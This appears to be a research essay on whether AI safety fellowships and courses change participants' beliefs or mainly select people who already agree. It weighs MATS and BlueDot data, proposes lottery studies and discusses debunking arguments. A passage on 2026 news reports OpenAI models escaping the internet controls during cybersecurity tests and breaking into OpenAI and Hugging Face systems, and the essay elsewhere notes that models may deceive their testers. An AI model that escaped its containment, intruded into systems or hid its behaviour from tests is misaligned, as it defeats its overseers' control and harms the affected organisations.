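The formula comes from MATS's analysis of its selection data, dated May 2026 and hosted on a separate website. MATS's program page confirms the 120 places and the staged admission, but doesn't give the formula or the number of applicants.

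Applicants' past involvement in AI safety seems to have counted for little by itself. The number of kinds of AI safety activity they listed predicted mentors' choices barely better than chance, and their years of involvement were only a slightly better predictor. Personal ties may have mattered more. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, 23 applicants were already trainees of Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models and mentors many MATS fellows. Mentors ranked 13 of the 23, including eight who had not passed the scoring stage. But Nanda presumably chose able trainees, so skill could also explain their success.

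### What applicants thought about the risks

One part of the MATS application concerned applicants' beliefs. It asked them to put AI risks in order and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. MATS reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of the applicants who scored in the top fifth and 3.8% of those who scored in the bottom fifth. Combining the figures for all five groups gives average scores of roughly 69 for all applicants and 77 for those whom mentors ranked.

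This eight-point gap is the most direct evidence that any of these programs selects people by outlook, but it doesn't show selection by belief in a catastrophe. An applicant who thinks every AI risk is tiny could still put the risks in the expected order, and a well-read sceptic might guess the order MATS had in mind. The gap may also partly reflect ability or experience. In MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, the risk ordering improved predictions of mentors' choices only slightly, if at all, once the analysis accounted for the main score.

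MATS openly selects for motivation. It wants to know whether applicants are working on AI safety "for the right reasons", and reviewers for some earlier cohorts scored applicants on their "AI safety motivation". In a memo that MATS cites in planning its autumn program, Chris Ackerman argues for filtering more aggressively for motivation.

### Dividing the credit between selection and training

A hypothetical example shows how much selection could contribute. Suppose half of 2,200 applicants are strongly concerned about an AI catastrophe, and MATS admits them at twice the rate of the rest. They would fill 80 of the 120 places, or 67%. If training then persuades 10 of the other 40 fellows and nobody becomes less concerned, 90 of the 120 fellows, or 75%, will be strongly concerned at the end.

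The share of people who are strongly concerned has risen by 25 percentage points since the application stage, with about 17 points coming from selection and 8 from training. If MATS had admitted strongly concerned applicants at four times the rate of other applicants, and training had still persuaded a quarter of the others, selection would account for more of the rise.

| | Admission at twice the rate | Admission at four times the rate |
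|---|---|---|
| Strongly concerned applicants | 50% | 50% |
| Strongly concerned fellows on the first day | 67% (80 of 120) | 80% (96 of 120) |
| Fellows persuaded by training | 10 of 40 | 6 of 24 |
| Strongly concerned fellows on the last day | 75% | 85% |
| Rise from selection | 17 points | 30 points |
| Rise from training | 8 points | 5 points |

Admission at twice the rate is plausible. Among MATS's real applicants, mentors ranked those in the top half by risk-ordering score a little more than twice as often as those in the bottom half. However, these halves differ in how they order risks, and we don't know how many people in either half are strongly concerned.

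Training is equally persuasive in both columns, but it adds fewer points in the second, only because fewer people there are left to persuade. A program could therefore be very good at changing minds even if most of its graduates' agreement came from admitting people who already agreed.

The totals can also hide changes of mind in both directions. If training had persuaded 15 fellows and dissuaded five others, the share on the last day would still be 75%. Researchers would have to track individual fellows' views to detect this.

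The example also doesn't cover who chose to apply, or what had already persuaded them. If only 10% of similar researchers who never applied are strongly concerned, the gap between them and the applicants is already 40 points, larger than any gap in the table.

### What the surveys of participants found

None of the published surveys can separate persuasion from selection. The closest attempt to measure a change in belief comes from ML Safety Scholars, a ten-week online program that the Center for AI Safety ran in 2022, mostly for undergraduates. Woodside's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports that all 63 graduates answered an anonymous survey at the end, which they had to complete to get their final stipend. The program made 44 of them think AI safety was a more important problem, by their own account, and made one think it was less important.

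Many of these students already knew the arguments. About 90% had some previous contact with effective altruism or AI safety, and 66% had read a book on AI safety. Even so, 70% felt that their concern had grown. But they judged this change only once, at the end, and the first-year seminarians described earlier reported larger changes than their before-and-after answers showed. Also, the question was about the importance of AI safety, which a student might rate higher because she has learned that useful research is possible, without thinking a catastrophe any more likely.

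Another 41 students dropped out. The most common reasons were personal, family or health problems (13) and wanting to spend time on other things (12). Eight had plagiarised, and eight found the material harder or more time-consuming than they had expected. Nobody is listed as leaving because they doubted the danger, although the 12 who preferred other things may include some doubters. Of the graduates, 70% became more concerned. If none of the dropouts did, the share among everyone who enrolled is 42%.

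Woodside, who managed the program, later thought it should have included more counterarguments. He also found that most graduates would not have taken part without the stipend, and five said money was their main motive. Paying students may therefore weaken selection by belief, since it attracts some people who wouldn't have come for the cause alone.

BlueDot has better data on careers than on beliefs. Its 2022 course offered places to 342 of 450 applicants, so admissions can't have been very selective. According to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, about 18 of the 342 were working on AI safety when they were admitted, and 123 were working on it roughly full-time by 2024. Of the additional 105, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field, and 20 had expressed no interest in it.

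Most of those 85 people seem to have been chosen because they already agreed, though the course may have helped them find jobs sooner. The other 20 might have been persuaded. BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course, but it had no comparison group, and jobs in AI safety became much easier to find over those two years. Some of the 20 may have taken a good job without changing their minds about the danger.

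A survey in the last week of a course like this would miss many people. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that attendance at a later BlueDot course was 67% by the eighth session and that only half of the participants completed a project.

MATS has some of the data it needs to measure whether fellows' views change during the program. Applicants for summer 2026 ranked AI risks, and mentors in earlier cohorts rated each fellow's "mission alignment" during the program. Comparing the two can't show whether a fellow changed, because one is the applicant's own answer and the other is a mentor's impression. MATS could instead ask fellows to rank the same risks again on the last day, which would take a few minutes. Some fellows might still give the answer they had learned MATS prefers.

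Other organisers have unpublished data. A commenter on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* offered to share data on attitudes before and after two Alignment Jams, and also mentioned a survey of 70 people about which arguments had converted them. Their answers would help show which arguments people remember as important, but memories of a conversion are unreliable.

The Harvard lecture is still the closest thing to a proper before-and-after measurement of the AI risk view. Even at an event lasting about an hour, Kestin and Soares could not match second answers for 40 of the 129 people who completed the first survey. Their results also show why the choice of question matters. The share of matched respondents who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority had hardly any room to grow, and rose from 93% before the lecture to 96% after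 it. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. A fellowship that asked only a yes-or-no question could miss a change in strength of agreement like this one, and might conclude that it had persuaded almost nobody.

### A lottery for places

The best test would be a lottery. If mentors judged 240 applicants about equally good, MATS could admit 120 of them at random, and researchers could question all 240 before the draw and after the program. The two groups should start with much the same beliefs, so a clear difference at the end would be the effect of the fellowship.

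With 120 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.36 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. The calculation is 2.8 × √(2/120), where 2.8 is 1.96 (for the 5% level) plus 0.84 (for the 80% chance). If applicants' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations is about 9 points.

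Without the first survey, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect is 0.36 standard deviations, and a real effect could easily be smaller. The largest change in the Wisconsin law students' opinions about lawyers' work was only about a quarter of a standard deviation. The first survey lets researchers compare people who started with similar opinions. If people's first and second answers have a correlation of 0.7, this lowers the smallest difference the study could reliably detect to about 0.26 standard deviations.

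MATS didn't have 240 such applicants in summer 2026, because mentors ranked only 189. With a lottery among all 189 for 126 places, a study could have detected a difference as small as about 0.43 standard deviations without using the first survey. Mentors might object to a lottery. But MATS calls fine distinctions among its top fifth of applicants "largely guesswork", so mentors might lose less than they expect if a lottery chose among that group.

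Some people who lost the draw would get in later. About 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. With three cohorts a year, the second survey would have to take place before many of those who lost the draw had started a fellowship. In any later survey, researchers should keep people in their original groups, because reclassifying those who got in later would move the most persistent applicants from one group to the other.

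BlueDot could run an easier version, without denying anyone a place, by randomizing when people start. Half of the people it accepted would begin at once and the other half two months later, and both groups would answer the same questions just before the second group began. With 1,000 people in each group, the study could detect a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations. Introductory courses are also a good place to look for persuasion, since newcomers were the most likely to raise their estimates at the Harvard lecture.

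### Why the existing cutoff is less useful

Mo and Conn studied Teach For America by comparing people just above and just below a score cutoff. That comparison would be difficult at MATS, which also uses a score to decide who reaches the last stage, because clearing the cutoff seldom leads to a place. In MATS's figures for empirical research, mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced in the regular way, and none of the 892 who had been turned down and had no special route in.

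Suppose clearing the cutoff raised an applicant's chance of becoming a fellow by 10 percentage points. If the fellowship changed beliefs by 0.36 standard deviations, people just above the cutoff would differ from people just below it by only 0.036 standard deviations. Detecting a difference that small would take about 100 times as many people as the lottery, or 12,000 on each side of the cutoff. MATS had 2,203 applicants in total.

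It isn't clear who was near the cutoff. The 14 lowest-scoring people who advanced averaged 0.06, while the 892 who didn't advance averaged 1.78, which would be impossible if the score alone had decided who advanced. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* says that the lowest-scoring applicants in the last stage had almost no chance, but its own table gives offer rates of 19%, 7%, 30% and 2% for the four lowest-scoring tenths of those applicants. Some low scorers may have come in by other routes. Researchers would have to find out how MATS made these decisions before they could use the cutoff.

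The 63 people on the waiting list would make a better comparison group. Mentors had ranked them too, so they probably resembled the 126 people who got offers much more than the average rejected applicant did. Researchers could survey both groups before MATS announced its decisions and again after the program, then compare how much each had changed. Mentors may still have preferred people who shared their outlook, which makes this comparison weaker than a lottery, but MATS could do it without changing its admissions process.

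Comparing one cohort's graduates with the next cohort's entrants would be easier still, but the kind of person who applies can change quickly. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that completed applications rose from 1,296 to 2,210 between the two most recent cohorts it covers. The share of applicants with a doctorate fell from 28% to 8%, although the education figures for the latest cohort omit about a quarter of applicants.

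Whichever design they choose, researchers from outside the program should collect the answers and promise applicants that MATS will never see them, so that nobody has a reason to exaggerate their concern. They should also pay rejected applicants, who have little other reason to help, for responding.

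## Where does the comparison with medicine, law, religion and movements break down?

Until someone runs a study like those, predictions about AI safety training have to rely on studies of older fields that differ from it. AI safety programs are much shorter than medical school, and nobody needs one to work in the field, so their influence should be weaker. But they teach a disputed claim that trainees can't easily check, which should make trainees more dependent on what their colleagues think. There has also been so much alarming news about AI in 2026 that a fellow could have become more worried over the summer without attending a program.

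### Weeks against years

An American doctor spends four years in medical school and at least three in residency. Even a MATS fellow who takes the longest extension finishes in about 15 months. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, an introductory course on how advanced AI might develop, takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. In each of the five sessions, participants spend three hours reading and writing, then two hours discussing the material online with about eight others.

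Shorter training should have a weaker socializing effect, particularly on identity. Medical students took several years to come to feel like doctors, and nobody gets very far in that process in five days. Beliefs may take less time to change, since a two-week economics course apparently affected how federal judges ruled.

The influence on fellows also lasts longer than a program's official length. A fellow may have spent a year in a student group beforehand and may work with the same people afterwards. MATS strongly encourages fellows to attend in person because it considers daily contact with the cohort and others in the field a core part of the program. If time in training matters as it seems to in medicine, fellows who stay for an extension should come to identify with the field more than equally committed fellows who leave after 12 weeks.

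### No licence to lose

A doctor needs a medical degree and a licence, and a medical board can take the licence away. By contrast, anyone can call themselves an AI safety researcher. BlueDot Impact tells applicants, "We don't care about your CV." People who finish its course get a digital certificate to share on LinkedIn, but the certificate doesn't give them any professional rights.

The more selective programs do screen their applicants. For winter 2027, MATS gives applicants a 20-minute reasoning test, and those who reach the empirical track's coding test spend another three to five hours on it. But someone MATS rejects can still publish research online or get a job in the field.

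Open entry probably weakens socialization, because people can skip the training and those who develop doubts can easily leave. A third-year medical student who loses interest in medicine has spent years on it and may have large debts, whereas someone who quits a BlueDot course has spent only a few evenings on it. If doubters leave instead of adjusting their views, selection will account for more of the agreement among those who remain.

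However, a licence also protects people who disagree with their colleagues. A doctor who thinks her profession prescribes too many antidepressants can say so and still see patients. An AI safety researcher has no licence and depends on grants, references and her reputation in a close-knit field, so disagreeing could do more harm to her career. Compared with doctors, AI safety researchers may therefore feel less pressure to conform if they are willing to leave the field, but more if they want to stay.

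### Claims that nobody can test directly

Doctors can test whether a drug prevents strokes by giving it to some patients and not to others, but the AI risk view concerns a catastrophe that hasn't happened. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University points out that researchers can't ethically "test to failure" when the failure might destroy civilisation, so they have to work with sparse and indirect evidence.

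He also warns that an advanced model might hide unsafe behaviour during a test, so a pass may be evidence of deception. A newcomer could easily take this too far and treat every result as a sign of danger. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. She expects a dangerous model to pass a test 60% of the time, because it can often hide what it would do, and a safe model to pass 95% of the time. Her estimate should rise to about 67% if the model fails and fall to about 14% if it passes. The possibility of deception makes a pass less reassuring, but a pass and a failure can't both raise her estimate.

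Trainees also can't assume that outsiders have checked what they hear. Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with a sample this small, as many as 28% of such papers might have had an independent check.

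Experts in AI safety and AI ethics don't agree on what counts as good evidence. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in the two fields and interviewed 17. The researchers agreed that studies of human subjects are valuable but disagreed about which methods produce valid evidence. Those with technical backgrounds tended to value such studies less and to work across disciplines less often. Many participants reported tensions with mentors or institutions. The survey recruited mainly from one conference, so it may not represent the field. Still, a fellow could well learn from her mentor which kinds of evidence to take seriously.

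All this should make socialization stronger than in medicine, because trainees who can't check a claim have to rely more on other people's judgement. But that doesn't guarantee that their beliefs will change. The existence of God can't be tested in a trial either, and the first-year seminarians hardly changed their ideas of God.

### A code of conduct without a disciplinary body

Navaie's response to these problems is a written code for AI safety research. Many professions have a code of conduct and a body that can punish members for breaking it, and his proposal would supply the first of these. It builds on norms of science that Merton described in 1942, including openness and organised scepticism. In simplified form, the eight rules in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* are:

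1. Register hypotheses in advance, and release code, data and models before publication unless there is a documented danger in doing so.
2. Report all results, including failures, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest.
3. Claim no more than the evidence supports.
4. Have at least one independent team try to break any major safety claim.
5. Keep data and models available to others, with clear version numbers.
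6. Publish critics' reports alongside the paper.
7. Keep an up-to-date record of what remains uncertain.
8. Label speculation as speculation, and have people argue the other side.

Claims with higher stakes would have to meet stricter requirements. Researchers exploring an early idea would only have to label guesses, note uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. If they claimed that a method reduces the risk of a catastrophe, an independent team would have to repeat the work or try to break it. Claims used to justify releasing a model would have to satisfy all eight rules. A 12-week fellowship project would often fall between the first two levels. Its researchers would have to plan their analysis in advance, report null results and give others the materials to repeat the work.

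The code would be hard to enforce because nobody can strike an AI safety researcher off a register. A company that adopted it alone would have to pay for audits and do research more slowly while its competitors carried on as before. Navaie recognises this and suggests three remedies. Conferences and journals could reject papers that don't comply, regulators could write similar requirements into their rules, and funders could spend 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims.

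Conferences have limited leverage over people who publish their work online without peer review. Funders look more promising, because a small group of donors pays for much of the field. But these donors would have to pay people to attack research they chose to fund.

Researchers could also appear to follow the rules without actually doing so. To discourage this, Navaie proposes random checks of published materials and a lottery to choose which important claims get independent verification. He has not yet shown that any of this improves research. His audit of eight influential papers tested whether people could apply the scoring system, and a second person scored only three of the papers. He writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but his table shows scores between 0.75 and 1 out of 2 for three of the four groups.

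If fellowships taught the code, trainees would practise doubting their own results, and outsiders could check more of what mentors tell them. This would probably reduce the group's influence on how trainees interpret experiments. It would have much less effect on opinions they pick up from friends at lunch, because the code covers published research, not conversation.

### Teaching a role and teaching a claim

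Medical and law schools mainly teach people how to perform a role. They teach facts too, but few people outside medicine dispute that bacteria cause infections. Many AI safety programs teach a claim that plenty of informed people reject.

Participants in BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course examine why the arrival of AI as capable as people "could be one of the most consequential periods in human history". The syllabus covers a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI progress speeds up dramatically, and threats such as engineered pandemics and humans gradually losing power to AI. BlueDot expects participants to leave with an opinion on which threats matter.

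The course is therefore more likely to change beliefs about AI than law school is to change political opinions, which few law professors try to change. But less of that change would count as socialization. Someone persuaded by a reading has learned from the syllabus, as a chemistry student does, and might have reached the same conclusion by reading it alone.

A claim on the syllabus is also easier to argue with than a hidden curriculum, because participants know what they are supposed to consider and can look for objections. In *Frontier AI Governance*, a longer course of about 40 hours, BlueDot Impact asks participants to come ready to "defend and revise" their views. By contrast, a medical student who learns from a surgeon's behaviour that consent is a formality may never notice that she has learned this.

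Teaching a disputed claim also increases selection. BlueDot Impact advertises its 25-hour *AGI Strategy* course to people who "don't think the people building AGI have a serious plan", so people who think the companies are doing fine probably won't enroll.

Religion is a better comparison than medicine or law here because seminaries, like AI safety programs, teach things that outsiders dispute. But newcomers to AI safety may hold their opinions less firmly than seminarians do.

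### Working for the companies that worry them

An anti-nuclear activist would seldom take a job at a nuclear power company, but graduates of AI safety programs often join the companies that build the most powerful AI. MATS reports that fellows from one large group of mentors often end up at Anthropic, OpenAI or Redwood Research, a nonprofit. Anthropic also runs its own fellowship and says that more than 35% of past fellows later joined the company full-time to work on safety.

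Some people who join these companies work on things other than safety. The 2024 *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* listed two alumni whose work at Anthropic included pretraining, the stage when a model learns from large amounts of text and gains most of its general abilities.

The prospect of a job may therefore affect the two halves of the AI risk view differently. Anthropic advertises its fellowship to people "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems" and interested in working there. Applying may strengthen an applicant's concern, just as job interviews softened some law students' opinions of large firms. But once she accepts an offer, she has an incentive to believe that her employer makes the world safer, or at least that a careful company should stay ahead of careless ones.

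We should then expect graduates at AI companies to be about as worried as those at nonprofits, but less opposed to building more powerful models. A survey that found this wouldn't prove that the job had changed anyone's mind, because people who already trusted the companies would have been more willing to apply. Researchers would need to ask fellows how worried they are, and whether they oppose building more powerful models, before they start looking for jobs.

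### When the news changes everyone's mind

MATS's 2026 summer program ran from June to August, an unusually eventful time for AI. On June 4, Anthropic called for a global mechanism to pause AI development and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's own models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity tests, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

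A week after the disclosure, employees of several AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to work out ways to slow AI development if that became necessary. They didn't ask any company to slow down immediately.

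The letter shows that concern was widespread in the industry, but it was not a rebellion by worried staff, since Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. The signatories disagreed, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. David Krueger told Nolan that for many people it was probably "just a general sense of uneasiness that a lot of things contribute to".

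These events make it hard to tell how much a fellowship changed fellows' views. If fellows' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe rose by 12 percentage points over the summer, but the average among people on the waiting list rose by 9, the fellowship added about 3.

Even those three points might depend on the news. Fellows could discuss the break-in every day with people who study this kind of behaviour, while someone on the waiting list might have read one article about it. The fellowship would then have amplified the event's effect, and it might have no such effect in a summer without such news. Researchers could check by repeating the comparison with several cohorts, which might also show that reassuring news had hidden some of a program's influence.

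It isn't clear how many signatories had attended an AI safety program, so the letter can't show how people without any training reacted. In a September statement from further outside the field (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called the behaviour of rogue models a "warning shot". But they were presumably worried already, since they had worked on those laws.

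Studies of older professions have the same problem to a lesser degree. Richard Nixon resigned between the two surveys of Wisconsin law students, and his resignation may have affected their politics. The Hugging Face break-in is a more serious problem because it bears directly on the belief in question. The Harvard lecture largely avoids the problem because little can happen in the news during an hour-long event.

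The table below compares the evidence for each mechanism, and for selection, in the older fields and in AI safety.

| Mechanism | Best evidence in the older fields | Evidence in AI safety | Does it plausibly carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional identity | With each year of school, more medical students thought of themselves as doctors | One resident's account of a summer at Constellation | Yes for fellowships and residencies, less so for short courses |
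| Specialist vocabulary | Recordings from eight law schools show professors changing how students talk about disputes | Experts who knew "instrumental convergence" were slightly less likely to call AI risks overstated | Probably for what people notice, but unclear for belief |
| Mentorship | Medical students said they copied senior doctors to some degree | A few MATS alumni described absorbing experienced researchers' outlook | Probably for research priorities, unknown for estimates of the danger |
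| Personal ties | Freedom Summer volunteers had closer ties to other participants than the no-shows did | Descriptions of a close-knit field, with no comparison of those who join and those who don't | Probably for joining, less clearly for belief |
| Direct teaching | Federal judges used more economic language after a two-week course | The Harvard audience's average estimate rose by about 6 points in an hour | Yes, though nobody knows how long it lasts |
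| The job market | Law students warmed to large firms while interviewing with them | Over a third of past fellows at Anthropic took jobs there, but their opinions over time are unknown | Yes, probably toward more worry about AI and less opposition to AI companies |
| Selection | Economics students in Zurich were less generous before their first lecture | MATS mentors more often ranked applicants who ordered AI risks in the expected way | Yes, and the ease of leaving may make it stronger |

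## Does it count against a belief that people acquired it in training?

A critic of AI safety programs might say that graduates think AI is dangerous only because someone trained them to think so. Philosophers call this kind of objection a debunking argument. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Graduates hold the AI risk view because of their training.
2. The training would have led them to hold it whether or not it was true.
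3. Therefore, their agreement is weak evidence that it is true.

The first premise is uncertain, since nobody has measured how much training changes these beliefs. Even if it is true, it alone gives little reason to doubt them. A chemistry graduate believes that water contains hydrogen because of her training, and nobody holds that against the belief, because her teachers would have taught her otherwise if chemists had found otherwise. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, that AI safety programs would have taught the same thing whatever the evidence showed.

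Suppose 80% of graduates would end up agreeing with the view whether or not it was true. An outsider who hears that a graduate agrees then learns nothing about whether the view is true. If 80% would agree if the view were true but only 40% if it were false, one graduate's agreement should raise the outsider's estimate that it is true from, say, 10% to about 18%.

The same argument applies to selection. If a program admitted only people who already held the view, its graduates would agree whether or not the view was true. An outsider would then have to ask what had persuaded them before they applied.

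The argument also doesn't show that the view is false, or that the graduates' reasons are bad. If a graduate describes an experiment, her listener can judge it without considering where she trained.

### Oxford and Harvard

The philosopher G. A. Cohen recalls in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a chapter of *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), that in 1961 he had to choose between Oxford and Harvard for graduate school. He chose Oxford and came to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements. An analytic statement, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is true because of what its words mean, while the truth of a synthetic one, such as "most bachelors own a kettle", depends on the facts.

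Peter Strawson defended the distinction at Oxford, while Willard Van Orman Quine rejected it at Harvard. Cohen later realised that philosophers of his generation tended to hold the view of the school where they had studied, though both groups knew the same arguments. He suspected that he would have rejected the distinction if he had gone to Harvard. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, quotes him calling this "disturbing", because studying at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

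Cohen makes the general point with identical twins who grow up apart, one Presbyterian and the other Catholic. When they meet, each knows the other's arguments and realises that she would probably have her sister's religion if they had swapped homes. Cohen argues that neither has good reason to prefer her own religion unless she can justifiably believe that her grounds are better than her sister's. By contrast, a man who learned as a child that the earth is round needn't worry that a flat-earth family would have taught him otherwise, because he has overwhelming evidence.

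Cohen wasn't sure his argument worked. It would make many ordinary beliefs irrational, including the egalitarianism he had learned in a communist home in Montreal.

An AI safety graduate's case falls somewhere between that of the twins and that of the man who believes the earth is round. She can point to experiments in which models deceived their testers, but other researchers know about those experiments and aren't convinced that a catastrophe is likely.

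Boot, in an essay also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, replies that Cohen confuses what started a belief with what sustains it. Cohen had studied articles for and against Quine before deciding that Quine was wrong, so his Oxford education was not the only thing sustaining his belief. Reflection can also overturn what people learned when they were young, as when David Hume gave up his Presbyterian faith. Similarly, a fellow might start worrying about AI because her friends do, and keep worrying because of results she has checked herself.

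This answers part of Cohen's worry, but Harvard's students had studied both sides too. Boot also accepts that upbringing partly shapes how people reflect, and concludes that holding such a belief without any doubt is irrational. The same caution applies to a fellow who checks the AI risk view using the vocabulary and research taste she learned from her program.

### When a graduate should lower her confidence

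According to Vavova, White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, traces Cohen's worry to disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be troubled that intelligent people at Harvard think he is wrong, and his own history gives him no further reason for doubt. If White is right, a fellow who learns that her training shaped her opinion has no new reason to doubt it, except that informed people disagree with her.

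Vavova thinks a belief's history can matter even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator brainwashed everyone into the same beliefs, nobody would dissent, but people who found out about the brainwashing should still doubt those beliefs.

She describes an imaginary experiment in which people watch a short video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. One participant finds the data convincing and buys her grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then tell her that half of the participants saw a version of the video with hidden images that primed them to read the data in a particular way. They won't say whether she was in that half.

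The participant can't reasonably reply that, since pet therapy works and she believes it does, she must have been lucky. She has to set aside her opinion of pet therapy and admit a 50% chance that something distorted her judgement. The experimenter might conceivably have been influenced by hidden images at some point too, but there is no particular reason to think so.

Vavova's rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or on the arguments for it. She rejects the stricter rule that people must first prove themselves reliable, because nobody could do that for all their beliefs at once. Her rule gives no formula for how much to revise.

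Cohen should probably have lowered his confidence. He had picked Oxford largely because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts, and he considered the two schools equally good. If there is a right answer, at least one school was leading its students to the wrong one, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. He would have had such a reason if he had known that Quine was so charismatic that students believed whatever he said, while Oxford's A. J. Ayer was dull.

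By this standard, graduates needn't doubt the AI risk view just because they learned it in a program, but they should if they discover, for example, that the organisers dropped every reading that made participants less worried.

Fellows have a harder time than Cohen did comparing themselves with people who trained elsewhere, because few fellows choose a program on a whim. Someone who picked MATS over an ordinary doctorate because she already feared AI can't assume that the doctorate would have made her a sceptic. She has to look further back, at whatever first made her worry about AI.

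### True beliefs that people learn by fitting in

Medical students learn many true things through socialization. A student may wash her hands between patients because the nurses glare at anyone who doesn't, and come to believe that handwashing prevents infections without ever reading a study. She is right, although the glares have no bearing on that.

Doctors also taught bloodletting for centuries, presumably in much the same way as handwashing. Socialization can pass on true and false beliefs equally well, so the fact that someone learned a belief this way doesn't show whether it is true. It matters more why the group holds the belief. If hospitals had found that clean hands made no difference, the custom might have faded and nurses might have stopped enforcing it. The student who learns the custom from them is therefore relying on the hospitals' evidence, which she has never seen.

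A fellow who copies her mentor's opinion of AI could be in the same position, if the mentor formed it carefully and would change it if the evidence changed. But the opinion probably depends less on evidence than it would in medicine, because claims about a catastrophe are much harder to test.

Training also influences beliefs in several ways, some of which bear on whether the beliefs are true. A fellow might become more worried about AI because she saw a model deceive its testers, because her friends are worried, or because she wants a job in the field. The deception she saw is evidence about AI. Her friends' opinions are evidence only if her friends have good reasons of their own, and her wish for a job is not evidence.

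### Sceptics had teachers too

Many people who doubt the AI risk view learned about AI in university departments or at technology companies, which have their own habits and interests. A doctoral student may hear senior researchers laugh at the idea of extinction and decide not to bring it up. An engineer who owns shares in her employer has a financial reason to think its products are safe. A critic could therefore make the same debunking argument about agreement among sceptics as about agreement among graduates.

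This reply is fair, but it doesn't make the graduates' agreement stronger evidence. If both groups would hold their opinions regardless of the truth, an outsider should discount both sets of opinions and look at the arguments.

The two influences may also differ in strength, since a doctorate lasts years and a fellowship lasts weeks. People's interests don't always predict their opinions. Many employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, though slower development could cost their employers money. An opinion that goes against someone's interests usually deserves extra weight, but this one deserves only a little, because some of the companies' leaders supported the letter and signing it probably took little courage.

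Forecasts could help show which setting is more sensitive to the truth. Researchers could ask AI safety graduates and equally experienced machine learning researchers to forecast the answers to 50 questions that will be settled within a year, such as whether a new training method stops models from deceiving testers. They could score each answer by squaring the gap between the forecast and the outcome. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a lower average is better.

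If one group scored better on average, that would be a reason to trust its judgement without assuming anything about catastrophe. But a group could be good at predicting next year's models and still be wrong about extinction.

Another test would check whether people change their minds in both directions. Researchers could write two versions of a report on an experiment, one in which a model hides what it is doing and another in which it behaves well. They would randomly give each person one version, ask how dangerous they think AI is, and explain afterwards that the results were invented. People who respond to evidence should become more worried after the first and less worried after the second, though perhaps only slightly. If graduates reacted only to the alarming version, that would support the second premise of the debunking argument in their case, as it would for sceptics who reacted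 only to the reassuring one.

### Accepting the conclusion without the arguments

The second premise may be most plausible for introductory reading groups. The organisers often volunteer because they think the problem is important, and they may not be experts in machine learning. They want to bring people into the field, so they have little incentive to dwell on weak points in the case for it. They might tell newcomers what the average AI researcher thinks of the danger without mentioning how widely researchers disagree.

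A participant may skim the reading, feel confused during the discussion and go along with the facilitator. She may leave believing AI is dangerous but unable to explain why or name a serious objection. If her group never discussed strong counterarguments, she would have reached the same conclusion whether or not any existed.

Organisers can reduce this risk by having people read during the meeting, asking someone to summarise the argument before the discussion, and inviting disagreement. They could also ask participants to write the best case against the AI risk view, then mix these essays with some by real sceptics. If a sceptic can't tell them apart, the participants have probably understood the sceptical view.

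Sceptics could apply the same test to their own view. Some of them may have rejected the AI risk view without meeting instrumental convergence, one of the main arguments for it, since most of the experts in Field's survey didn't know what it was.

Someone can do useful safety work without having examined the whole case that AI is dangerous. A good programmer, for example, can build a reliable test for deception even if she took the danger on trust. But her agreement that the danger is real then adds almost no evidence beyond the agreement of the people she trusted.

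### Why 100 graduates are not 100 witnesses

If a mistake in an article leads all 100 graduates of a program to overestimate the danger of AI, asking more than one of them won't reveal the error, because they all got it from the same article.

Real graduates share only some of their errors. If their errors are equally large on average and any two graduates' errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* graduates' estimates is about as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

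*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

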